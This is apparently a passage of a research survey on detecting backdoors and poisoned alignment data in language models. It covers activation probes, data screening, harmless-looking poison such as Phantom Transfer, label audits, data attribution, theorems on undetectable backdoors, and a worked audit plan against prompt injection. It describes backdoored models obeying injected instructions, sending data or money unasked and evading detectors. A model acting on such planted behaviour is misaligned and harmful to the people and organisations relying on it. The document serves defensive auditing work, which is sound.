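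Every ranking puts some group at the top, even when the model is clean. The study does not report how often an auditor would wrongly suspect a cleanly fine-tuned model, and the researchers warn that clean models can differ in how they handle harmful requests. When the researchers tried to train a backdoor to evade this detector, the backdoor became weaker, but they did this with only one backdoor.

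### Reading internal activity with probes

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to predict what the model is doing. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained linear probes on generic pairs of contrasting examples. The probes could predict when models of the kind studied in *Sleeper Agents* were about to misbehave.

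Such probes can detect when a prompt activates the backdoor, but they do not find that prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that an auditor has such prompts. The probes may therefore be more useful for monitoring a model in use, when an attacker supplies the trigger.

Later studies found that a trigger can be easy to see inside a model even when its effect is hard to interpret. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria in Paris studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when triggered. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change of language. Switching off certain other features did suppress the change. The researchers already knew the triggers,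 so they could compare prompts with and without them.

When Hughes and colleagues searched without that knowledge, they could not recover backdoors from directions in the activations. The direction associated with a backdoor often differed from the one associated with the behaviour it produced. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* offers a possible explanation for backdoors that stop a model from refusing. Adding the trigger to a harmful request made the model's internal representation of it resemble that of a harmless request. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests might therefore miss them when the backdoor is active.

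Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor knows the harmful behaviour and wants to find its trigger. They searched only for triggers with a meaning, such as a statement about the year, rather than arbitrary strings. Their method adjusts the model's activations until the behaviour appears, then compares the adjustment with known features to work out what the trigger might mean. It succeeded with simple experimental backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

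### Looking for a general weakening

The table shows what each method requires besides the weights and whether it might find a fault like the one PoisonedAlign plants. No one appears to have tried any of these methods on the PoisonedAlign models, so the last column is a judgement based on how the methods work.

| Method | What else the auditor needs | Could it find a fault like PoisonedAlign? |
|---|---|---|
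| Candidate triggers and curvature | The suspected behaviour and a list that includes the trigger | Unlikely, because there is no secret trigger |
| Microsoft's scanner | A way to score the suspected behaviour | Perhaps, if the model repeats poisoned examples |
| Comparison of weights | The original model, the training recipe and clean data | Perhaps, but testing injections directly would be easier |
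| High-temperature sampling | A way to recognise the harmful output | Unlikely to add anything to ordinary injection tests |
| Activation matching | A clean public model and suitable test prompts | Perhaps, if the prompts contain injections |
| Probes | Examples of the behaviour | They might detect obedience to an injection, but not its cause |

Hughes and colleagues consider a model suspicious if it is easy to jailbreak in many ways, even when a token search finds no trigger. For prompt injection, at least, this is weak evidence, because poisoned Llama-2 was no more vulnerable than clean Llama-3 on the strict measure.

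The first step of Microsoft's scanner might be useful even if the rest fails. If a poisoned model repeated its training examples, a reader might notice texts that contain a second instruction and answers that follow it. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only backdoors planted through SFT, whereas the main PoisonedAlign experiments used DPO. It is unclear whether models memorise preference data as readily as SFT data.

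Comparing weights does not depend on a trigger, so it could in principle reveal a general weakening. But an auditor with a suitable control model could instead run the same injections on both models. That test would also show what the fault does, whereas a difference in weights shows only that the training differed.

Haselhorst and colleagues say their method cannot find a behaviour that isn't limited to a narrow condition, because the copy would learn it from ordinary prompts. PoisonedAlign may be a partial exception, since ordinary prompts seldom contain a second instruction that conflicts with the first. An auditor could add prompts with conflicting instructions to the test set and see whether they rank near the top. To interpret a high rank, the auditor would need to know how much honestly trained models differ on the same prompts.

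## What does access to the training data add?

An auditor with access to the alignment data can search it for poisoned examples instead of testing the model for their effects. The auditor can do this before training and without guessing a trigger. A backdoor that never activates in a million test conversations may be obvious in the examples used to plant it.

### Screening the examples

In screening, a classifier or language model checks every example, or a random sample, and marks the suspicious ones for a person to read. Lamerton and Roger tried this on the data they had used to make their models secretly loyal to one politician. They mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary chatbot conversations at three rates and drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture. Claude Haiku 4.5 then rated how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5.

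| Poisoned share of the whole mixture | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned conversations among them |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Questioning the models trained on these mixtures revealed far less. The loyalty appeared three times in 300 conversations with Petri, and only when Petri had already been given both the politician's identity and the kind of user. Screening worked because the poisoned conversations openly encourage extreme acts.

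The monitor gave the top rating to two harmless conversations in every mixture, while the expected number of poisoned ones in the sample fell from about 12 to 3. So the drop in the poisoned share of the flagged conversations, from 71 to 33 percent, doesn't mean that the monitor got worse.

These counts are tiny, but they allow a rough projection. Suppose the monitor flags 40 percent of poisoned examples and 2 percent of harmless ones. If 1,000 examples were poisoned in a set the size of Olmo 3's SFT data, which has 2.27 million examples, the monitor would flag about 400 poisoned examples and 45,000 harmless ones. Someone reading the flagged examples in random order would have an even chance of finding a poisoned one among the first 80. Screening could therefore reveal that the data had been poisoned, but deleting every flagged example wouldn't make it safe, because 600 poisoned examples would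 remain, more than Souly and colleagues needed for their fine-tuning backdoors.

### Poison that looks harmless

Screening the training data fails if the poisoned examples look normal. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) built datasets that appear only to teach a model to answer briefly. Models trained on them also came to favour a chosen target: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. The researchers measured this by asking each model 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, leader or country and counting the answers that named the target.

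They tested eleven data-level defences, including a control that deletes 10 percent of the examples at random. Some defences had unrealistic help. The informed word filter compared the poisoned data with a clean version of it, and the informed judge received a full description of the attack. The classifier had trained on real poisoned examples for all four targets. Four other methods (Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE and Isolation Forest) convert each example into numbers that represent its meaning, then look for unusual groups or outliers.

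The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after training on the defended data, in percent.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion (control) | 66 | 78 | 59 | 36 |
| Word frequency | 72 | 84 | 59 | 36 |
| Word frequency, informed | 68 | 84 | 57 | 34 |
| Language-model judge | 74 | 62 | 47 | 34 |
| Language-model judge, informed | 46 | 68 | 55 | 32 |
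| Paraphrasing every answer | 32 | 24 | 22 | 52 |
| Four methods that look for groups or outliers (lowest to highest) | 50–72 | 64–82 | 49–76 | 30–36 |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34 | 56 | 0 | 36 |

With 50 questions, each figure has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, so many of these differences could be chance. Only the classifier stopped an attack completely, and only for one target. Paraphrasing more than halved three of the four rates for this model, so Draganov and colleagues understate its effect here when they call the reductions marginal. Even with paraphrasing, the model still named the target in 22 to 52 percent of answers, while cleanly trained models almost never did.

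The word filters and judges flagged between 0.1 and 5.8 percent of the poisoned examples. The uninformed judge flagged at most 1.2 percent of them, compared with 7.8 percent of the examples in a clean dataset. But the uninformed versions of both methods caught every poisoned example in a conventional backdoor dataset, so poor design alone doesn't explain the low detection rates.

The attack also has limits. Every example in these tests was poisoned, and success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, unlike in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) also reports that adding clean answers weakens the attack. An annotator who contributes a few hundred examples to a large mixture would therefore struggle to use it, whereas someone who supplies most of the data might succeed. The attack plants a preference, and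 the researchers did not test whether it could also make a model write insecure code or become more vulnerable to prompt injection.

Questioning the finished models worked better than screening here. A judge flagged a problem in every evaluation that questioned the pro-Reagan models directly, but also in 30 percent of the evaluations that questioned the clean control. This fault shows up in answers to ordinary questions, unlike the loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted. Direct questioning did much worse when Draganov and colleagues planted a preference that needed a trigger.

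Poison may also be detectable across a whole dataset even when it can't be detected in any single example. Suppose it shifts some property of each text by 0.05 standard deviations. That is far too little to identify one example, but the average of 10,000 examples has a standard error of 0.01 standard deviations, so the shift would be five standard errors. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that the topic of the planted preference can be found by comparing simple numerical representations of the text with a clean baseline, which the auditor may be able to estimate. The auditor could then question the model about that topic or reject the whole dataset, though the topic alone wouldn't show which examples to remove.

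### Labels that contradict the policy

In preference data, the fault may be in the label rather than in either response. An auditor can check the labels against the developer's own policy. If the model should refuse to help with burglary under that policy, a pair that prefers burglary advice to a refusal is mislabeled, whoever wrote it. To find such pairs, the auditor can give a judge model the policy and both responses without showing which one the dataset prefers. A person can then read the pairs where the judge disagrees with the label.

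Many disagreements will be honest mistakes. For example, *RE-PO* (2025) describes a pair in a standard dataset where the prompt allows only a single number. The preferred response gives the right number, then continues with pages of unrelated problems, some of them solved incorrectly.

Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data in *Clean First, Align Later*. Removing pairs that a majority of six public reward models considered mislabelled gave the highest average reward on all four datasets. On one safety dataset, the average reward rose from 6.3 to 8.5 when they removed these pairs, but fell to 3.2 when they reversed the labels instead. Removing a doubtful pair is therefore safer than reversing its label. The study dealt with ordinary noise, so it doesn't show how many deliberately poisoned pairs the majority vote would catch.

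A PoisonedAlign pair contradicts any policy that requires the model to ignore instructions in its data. A judge given this policy could probably recognise the contradiction, but one asked only for the more helpful answer might miss it. The judge might even obey the injected instruction. Shao and colleagues did not try using a judge to check the pairs.

With thousands of doubtful labels, an auditor also needs to know which ones matter most. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used a sparse autoencoder to find 32 features in a reward model's activations that relate to safety, such as one for harmful or discriminatory content. They scored each response by subtracting the activity of its unsafe features from that of its safe ones and dividing by its length. The score of a pair is then

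pair score = score of preferred response − score of rejected response

A high score means the pair strongly teaches safe behaviour. To test the ranking, the researchers reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, trained new reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and compared them with models trained after random label reversals. The table shows the percentage of the time each reward model preferred the right answer.

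| Reward model and test | No labels reversed | 0.5% reversed at random | 0.5% reversed, highest scores | 5% reversed at random | 5% reversed, highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, safety | 92.3 | 93.2 | 83.1 | 92.8 | 71.8 |
| 1B, chat | 89.4 | 91.9 | 89.1 | 84.1 | 91.3 |
| 3B, safety | 94.9 | 94.7 | 86.9 | 93.9 | 75.1 |
| 3B, chat | 89.1 | 90.2 | 90.8 | 84.6 | 90.5 |

Reversing the pairs ranked most influential, about 510 or half a percent of the dataset, lowered the safety score by 8 to 9 points but left the chat scores almost unchanged. A developer who checked only the chat score would have missed the damage. Developers could also use the ranking defensively, by having people check the few hundred most influential pairs.

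When Shi and colleagues instead removed the 4 percent of pairs with the lowest scores, safety rose by 1.9 and 1.6 points. They removed these pairs from the original data, so the study does not show whether the ranking can find labels that an attacker has reversed. If the auditor's reward model learned from the poisoned data, its features might also be misleading. The experiments also did not use the reward model to train a language model.

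Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) prove in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* that, for a simplified version of DPO, the number of labels an attacker must reverse grows at least in proportion to how strongly the clean data pull the model away from the attacker's target.

### Tracing a behaviour to examples

If a finished model behaves badly, the auditor can look in the training data for examples that may have caused the behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two ways to do this. The auditor can search the data for text that the model reproduces almost word for word, or estimate how training on each example changed the weights. The second method can also find influential examples that the model never repeats.

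*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) traced a real fault in OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo family. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter model sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless condition, such as a word limit. It did so in 7.63 percent of responses to 120 such requests, compared with almost none before DPO.

For each of the 378,341 preference pairs, the researchers subtracted the model's average activations on the rejected response from those on the preferred one. They computed a similar difference between harmful and harmless responses to prompts that brought out the fault, then ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched it in direction. In many of the top pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Nobody had planted these pairs, which came from an automated process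 that collected responses from 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them.

Ranking the whole dataset this way cost about $30, compared with $320 for a method based on weight changes and $500 for a language-model judge. When the researchers removed the top 3,000 pairs and retrained, the judge did better than the activation method, with a harmful rate of 3.5 percent against 5.1. With 30,000 pairs removed, the activation method did better, at 2.9 percent against 3.6. Removing 30,000 random pairs left the rate at 6.7 percent.

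### Retraining without a source

A high rank suggests that an example caused the behaviour, but retraining without it is a more direct test. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for tracing methods, also uses retraining to check them. The same test works for whole sources of data. Suppose a developer has trained a model on five sources, A to E, and finds that it obeys too many injected instructions. The developer retrains it five times, leaving out a different source each time, and runs the same 1,000 injections on every version. The results in this example are invented.

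| Training data | Injections obeyed |
|---|---|
| All five sources | 58% |
| All five, different random seed | 60% |
| Without A | 57% |
| Without B | 59% |
| Without C | 34% |
| Without D | 58% |
| Without E | 56% |

The effect of a source is the rate with all the data minus the rate without that source. For C, this is 58 − 34 = 24 percentage points, while changing the random seed moved the rate by only 2 points. Something in C therefore causes much of the problem.

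C might still be data written in good faith that teaches the model to follow instructions of every kind. To check, the developer can divide C by contributor and repeat the test. If leaving out one person's 200 examples lowers the rate to 35 percent, the developer has reason to read those examples closely.

The test can miss poison that comes from two sources. If C and D each contain enough to plant the fault, leaving out either one changes little. The developer could leave out pairs of sources, but 20 sources make 190 pairs. It takes fewer training runs to start with a trusted base set and add each source to it separately, as the Olmo 3 team did when comparing SFT data. The fault would then appear when either C or D is added, although this version could miss poison that works only when both are present.

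Xiao and Aranguri applied the idea to the 20 models that had supplied OLMo 2's responses. They identified the four whose preferred responses appeared unusually often among the top-ranked pairs, removed all the data from those four, and retrained. With the best ranking method, the harmful rate fell from 7.63 to 1.17 percent. GSM8K accuracy rose from 72.5 to 74.2 percent, so removing the data did no visible harm to arithmetic. Retraining without the data from four randomly chosen models would show how much of the improvement came from using less data.

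All these retraining tests work only if testers can trigger the behaviour. If nobody knows that a date triggers the SilentCall backdoor, a version trained without the poisoned source may look the same as the others in ordinary tests. Screening doesn't require triggering the behaviour, so it remains useful even when questioning the model has found nothing.

### Who has the data?

Usually only the developer can do this work. Someone who downloads a model gets its weights and perhaps a general description of the training. According to Xiao and Aranguri, OLMo is the only recent, competitive open model family whose developer has also released the post-training data and intermediate checkpoints needed for their experiments. A company that fine-tunes a commercial model can inspect its own examples but not the examples the provider used earlier.

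Even the developer may no longer have all the training data. A dataset's publisher can change or withdraw it, and a company may have to delete users' conversations. The developer should therefore record where each file came from, who contributed to it, how it was processed, and which models trained on it. The developer should also record why it chose the file, since poisoned data can raise a test score. A checksum of each file lets an auditor confirm later that a surviving copy is the one the developer used.

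Some records take less computation to make during training than afterward. *Traceprop* (2026) describes a system that stores a compressed record of each example's effect on the weights, along with the file the example came from. Tracing methods that start from a finished model need one or two more passes through the training data to collect similar information.

If a supplier later turns out to have sold poisoned data, records of where each model's training data came from show which models to test again or retrain. They can't show what a deleted example contained, and a correctly recorded source can still be malicious.

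## Can any test show that a model is clean?

No test of a finished model can prove in general that nobody has tampered with it. Mathematicians have described backdoors that no practical test would reveal. But to plant one, an attacker must control much more than the alignment data, and a fault planted through poisoned examples may be far easier to find.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

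In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications it kept back. But the company could add a backdoor that approves any application after a tiny change to the amount requested, and then sell this service to applicants.

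"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), whatever method is used to train it. Without a secret key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored version and the original differ, so the two are equally accurate. Someone who sees a few inputs that activate the backdoor still can't make new ones.

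"Efficiently" means the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Trying every possible input would eventually expose the backdoor, but for inputs of realistic size this would take far too long.

The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but that no efficient algorithm can reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, because nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

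An auditor with the weights might notice that this classifier contains something extra, even if they couldn't activate it. In a stronger but much narrower white-box result, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an efficient auditor with the weights and the training data may be unable to tell a backdoored network from a clean one. The proof covers two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer and randomly drawn first-layer weights. It also assumes that certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard, including some about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

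*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the white-box result to some deep networks, where even an examiner with unlimited computing power can detect the backdoor only slightly better than by guessing. The result requires the first layer to stay random, whereas a language model normally learns its first layer. The later layers must also not stretch or shrink differences too much. The result covers only a special kind of backdoor, which makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output.

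*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues say that its method is far from practical and that even the backdoor-free models in its proof must contain deliberately scrambled programs.

### The same answers until the next training step

*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on black-box testing without relying on cryptography. Two models can give the same answer to every possible query and still react very differently to further training.

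Two simple models show how this can happen. Each multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. The weights are 1 and 1 in model A, and 10 and 0.1 in model B. Both return their input unchanged, so no query can distinguish them. Each model then takes one training step on a single example with input 1 and target 2, using a learning rate of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss. A's weights both become 1.1, so it returns 1.21 for an input of 1. B's weights become 10.01 and 1.1, so it returns about 11 for the same input.

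In a larger network, the weights of two successive linear layers form matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂. For any invertible matrix *A*,

*W*₂*W*₁ = (*W*₂*A*⁻¹)(*A**W*₁)

Replacing the left side with the right side doesn't change the network's answers, but it changes how the network responds to training. Bakman and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an attacker can choose *A* so that one training step on a given dataset produces a forbidden answer, even if the dataset is harmless. If the hidden layer has *h* units, one step can produce up to *h* − 1 forbidden answers. No number of queries made before the step can rule this out.

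The researchers then tried something similar with two language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. Instead of using the exact construction, they trained the models to behave well at first but badly after one more training step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. They tested safety with harmful requests from AdvBench, honesty with questions from TriviaQA, and privacy with questions about invented authors whose details the models were supposed to have forgotten.

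The table gives the results for the altered models in percent. The last four columns show the score after one step on the original 32 examples, on other Alpaca examples, on Dolly (another instruction dataset) and on GSM8K.

| Model and measure | Before the step | Same Alpaca examples | Other Alpaca examples | Dolly | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, safe responses | 95.4 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 22.3 | 92.3 |
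| Llama, correct answers | 54.9 | 6.2 | 8.1 | 52.6 | 54.9 |
| Llama, private information recovered | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Mistral, safe responses | 94.8 | 4.4 | 23.2 | 8.0 | 85.3 |
| Mistral, correct answers | 61.4 | 12.6 | 14.1 | 18.5 | 52.8 |
| Mistral, private information recovered | 0 | 100 | 100 | 17.5 | 0 |

The unaltered models remained fairly stable under the same steps, which moved Llama's AdvBench score by at most 1.2 points and Mistral's by at most 6.6. Tests run before the step also gave little warning. The altered Llama scored 2 to 4 points below the original on five safety and honesty tests, while the altered Mistral scored almost 10 points above the original on AdvBench.

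The effect depended on the data and size of the training step. One step on GSM8K's arithmetic problems did little damage. When the researchers tried to build models that would fail after a step ten times smaller, the models either performed badly before the step or hardly changed after it. In a two-page summary, Bakman and colleagues describe the failure as persisting across step sizes and hundreds of steps, but the smallest step in the full study is an exception.

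Unlike the models in the theorem, the altered language models did not match the originals on every query, so a broader test might have exposed them. Bakman and colleagues reply that an attacker can train the model to pass any known test. They do not claim that such faults arise in ordinary training, and they leave attacks that use only poisoned data to future work.

An auditor with the weights can look for this fault by fine-tuning a copy of the model and repeating the tests. One fine-tuning step on ordinary Alpaca examples would have revealed it in both models, but a step on GSM8K could have missed it. A customer should therefore run this check with the data they plan to use, and repeat it before each update.

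Customers can't count on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can rewrite any neural network so that it gives the same answers but no longer changes under standard gradient training.

### Defences that do not search the model

A defender who can't find a backdoor in advance might still recognise a triggered input when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* as a game about functions that answer yes or no. The attacker starts with a clean function, receives a randomly drawn trigger, and must then change the function's answer on the trigger while changing at most a share ε of all its answers. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must decide which.

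If computing time is no concern, the defender's best chance of winning is roughly

1 − *c* × *d* × ε

when ε is small. Here *c* is a constant and *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the permitted functions are. It is the largest number of inputs on which they can produce every possible pattern of answers.

The formula implies that a rare trigger helps this defender. The defender trains several new models on small random samples of the suspect function's answers. If the trigger is rare, most samples contain no altered answers, so most of the new models learn the normal behaviour. The defender then runs them all on the suspicious input and takes the majority answer. If that answer differs from the suspect function's, the input is probably a trigger.

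This would be hard to apply to a language model. A network with billions of parameters can have a VC dimension so large that the formula is useful only for extremely rare triggers. The general method also takes too long to run. Christiano and colleagues prove that a fast version exists for functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. For general computer programs, they prove under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient defence exists, but they think the counterexample in their proof is unlikely to arise from ordinary training.

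The positive results also assume a random trigger, because an attacker who could choose it freely would have too easy a task. Real attackers usually choose their triggers, so these results don't directly apply to them.

Another approach is to remove a backdoor without finding out whether there is one. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Suppose a program adds and subtracts but keeps only the last two digits, and someone has made it give a wrong answer to 37 + 25. The user picks a random number, such as 60, and asks for 37 + 60, which gives 97. Then 25 − 60 gives 65, because −35 and 65 differ by 100. Adding 97 + 65 gives 62, which is the right answer, and the program never received the question 37 + 25.

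This also works if the program has many faults. If it is wrong on a random 15 percent of questions, all three steps are right about 61 percent of the time. Repeating the calculation with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

The method works because a known rule combines the answers to random sums into the answer the user wants. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for tasks whose true answers approximately follow certain functions, such as linear or polynomial ones. Nobody seems to have found such a rule for deciding whether to obey an instruction in an email. The researchers describe their work as preliminary evidence that the idea could help real systems.

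A customer could also ask the trainer for a mathematical proof that the training, including the choice of random numbers, was carried out as agreed. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues discuss this as a way to prevent undetectable backdoors. Such a proof would not help against poisoned alignment data, because training carried out as agreed on poisoned data still produces a poisoned model.

### How far do the theorems apply to poisoned data?

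The undetectable backdoors described above need a trainer who designs the model or controls its random numbers. An annotator can only supply examples, and the model has to learn the planted behaviour from them through ordinary training. Existing statistical methods did little against the harmless-looking data of Draganov and colleagues, although Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had expected such methods to detect traces of poisoning. But avoiding a few detectors is much easier than avoiding every efficient test, and direct questions did expose the finished models' preference for Reagan.

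Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a limit on detecting backdoors planted through ordinary training on poisoned data in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. If the number of possible training examples is unlimited, every detector faces some combination of clean and poisoned data on which it does no better than guessing. This holds even if the detector can inspect the training data and knows what clean data look like. Roughly, the poison could be a secret selection of examples that would each be unremarkable in a clean dataset.

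This is weaker than the result for the bank's classifier, because each detector fails against some attack but a different detector might catch it. The theorem's definition of poison also includes data from any sufficiently different source, whether or not the trained model misbehaves, so some of the undetectable cases may be harmless. Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector must assume something about the attack, and that detection can still work in specific situations.

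Kaneko's October 2026 preprint, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that ordinary poisoning cannot give a trigger cryptographic protection. Suppose an attacker plants a trigger rule with 10,000 examples, and the rule affects training only through the responses paired with the prompts. A defender who has 10,000 similar prompts, each correctly marked as triggered or not, can run the same training and learn the rule about as well as the poisoned model did. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the poisoned model can't learn it either.

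Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. An easy rule depended on one secret position in the list. With 10,000 triggered examples, the poisoned models distinguished triggered from untriggered lists with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models with 85 to 93 percent. A hard rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Both sets of models performed at chance level on new lists, although the poisoned models had memorised many of their training examples.

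An auditor who doesn't know the trigger usually has no marked examples, so this result doesn't solve the problem of finding a backdoor. In another experiment, Kaneko gave the defender examples found by an existing trigger search that started with the attacker's output. From these, the defender could learn triggers made of up to eight strings that had to appear together, but usually failed with ten. The theorem is also about learning the trigger rule, not deciding whether a model contains a backdoor.

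A passed test can be useful evidence without being proof. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a model has a fixed-output backdoor of the kind Microsoft's scanner looks for. The scanner missed 5 of 41 such models and flagged no clean ones. If those rates held for the auditor's model, the chance of a backdoor after a pass would be

(0.05 × 5/41) / (0.05 × 5/41 + 0.95) ≈ 0.6 percent

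If a model had a 5 percent chance of containing a backdoor that no test could detect, the chance would still be 5 percent after the model passed a test. Nobody appears to have planted such a backdoor in a language model by poisoning its alignment data. Researchers often found the backdoors planted in experiments when they used methods suited to the type of backdoor.

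## How would a targeted audit be put together?

Suppose an insurance company wants a model to read claims. Claimants send letters, receipts and garage invoices, and the model summarises each file, looks up the policy and drafts a reply. It can also send emails and request small payments. The insurer has picked an aligned model with 8 billion parameters and good benchmark scores. A small software company fine-tuned it from a public model for office work. Most of the rates used to plan this hypothetical audit come from published experiments.

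### Naming the feared behaviours

The insurer starts by writing down what would hurt it:

- The model obeys an instruction hidden in a claimant's document.
- The model sends data or money somewhere without being asked, perhaps only on certain dates or for certain customers.
- The model assesses the same claim differently when only the claimant's name or region changes.

Each fear needs a definition that a tester can check. For the hidden instruction, the insurer counts the attack as successful whenever the log shows that the model sent the email or made the payment requested in the document, even if it also summarised the file correctly. This corresponds to the loose measure that Shao and colleagues used.

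The insurer doesn't test whether some trigger would make the model explain how to pick a lock, because only its own claims staff will talk to the model. This is reasonable, but a good audit result won't show whether the model has such a backdoor.

### Finding a reference model

Without a baseline, an auditor can infer little about tampering from how often a model obeys injections. Shao and colleagues report average strict success for 12 clean and 12 poisoned training runs across DPO and supervised fine-tuning. The clean models scored between 0.21 and 0.54 and the poisoned ones between 0.37 and 0.70. An auditor who flagged every model above 0.50 would miss four of the poisoned models and wrongly flag two of the clean ones.

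The reference model also needs the same kind of training as the model being audited. Llama-3 scored 0.37 after clean DPO on the ORCA-DPO data and 0.54 after clean supervised fine-tuning on the same data. That 0.17 gap is larger than the effect of poisoning on Llama-2 or Falcon. If an auditor compared a clean model trained by supervised fine-tuning with a reference trained by DPO, more test prompts would only make a false finding of poisoning look more certain.

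The insurer therefore asks the software company how it trained the model. The company used three public datasets and one it bought from a contractor, and it agrees to train the model again without the contractor's data. Such a run took Shao and colleagues about 0.7 hours on a graphics processor with only 1,000 examples, but a realistic dataset would take much longer.

Comparing the model with a control trained without the contractor's data can show whether that data made the model easier to attack. If the poison is in one of the public datasets, both models have it and the comparison won't reveal it. The software company could also be the attacker and supply any model it liked as the control, so an auditor whom the insurer trusts should run the training, or at least watch it.

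Often no control is available. The next best reference is a group of models that other people fine-tuned from the same public model for similar work. The group has to be fairly large, because a clean suspect compared with five similar models still has a one in six chance of being the easiest to attack. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes 19 comparison models.

If there is no usable reference, the insurer can set a limit on the failure rate it will tolerate instead of testing for tampering. To show with 95 percent confidence that less than 1 percent of injection attempts cause an unauthorised payment, it needs about 300 attempts that cause none. Many models that nobody tampered with would fail, but the insurer loses the same money whether someone poisoned the model or its maker trained it badly.

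### How many prompts?

Let *p*₁ be the reference's true rate of obeying injections, *p*₂ the suspect's, and *p̄* the average of the two. The number of independent prompts that each model needs is approximately

*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

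For Llama-3's strict scores of 0.39 and 0.66, the numerator is (1.38 + 0.57)², or about 3.8. Dividing by the squared difference between the scores, 0.27², gives 53 prompts after rounding up. The table adds two other results from the same study.

| Result used for planning | Reference | Suspect | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, HH-RLHF, strict measure | 0.39 | 0.66 | about 53 |
| Llama-3, HH-RLHF, loose measure | 0.55 | 0.66 | about 310 |
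| Falcon, ORCA-DPO, strict measure | 0.40 | 0.46 | about 1,070 |

The number of prompts needed varies with the inverse square of the gap, so a fault half as large takes roughly four times as many. An insurer that chose the number using the strict scores and then counted payments would have far too few prompts, because the poison changed that looser measure much less.

The formula assumes the prompts are independent. Suppose the insurer writes 40 documents and makes ten versions of each by changing names and amounts. If the outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the 400 prompts carry only as much information as about 143 independent ones (400/(1 + 9 × 0.2)). Writing 400 different documents takes longer but makes a much better test. Both models should receive the same documents, which usually makes the comparison more precise than the formula suggests.

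Hidden commands call for a different plan, with only a few requests in each of many contexts, because the SilentCall backdoor fired almost every time its trigger was present. If a hidden command appears in at least half of triggered requests, five triggered requests have a 97 percent chance of revealing it. With 5,000 requests, the insurer can cover 1,000 contexts, including dates in the coming years, regions, types of policy and kinds of customer. This would probably still miss a trigger that is one exact phrase.

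### Setting the alarm before the test

The insurer should decide what counts as an alarm before it sees any results. Otherwise it could try several measures and thresholds until one gives the answer it wants.

Two of its tests, the injection test and the test for unequal treatment, compare rates with the reference. If each has a 5 percent chance of showing a difference that isn't there, the chance of at least one such mistake is almost 10 percent. Allowing 2.5 percent for each keeps the total near 5 percent, but raises the number of injection prompts needed from about 310 to 375. The insurer uses 400 and will raise an alarm if the suspect obeys at least 32 more injections than the reference, a gap of 8 percentage points.

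A second clean control, trained with a different random seed, would show whether the 8-point threshold is high enough. If the two controls differ by nearly 8 points, the threshold is too low.

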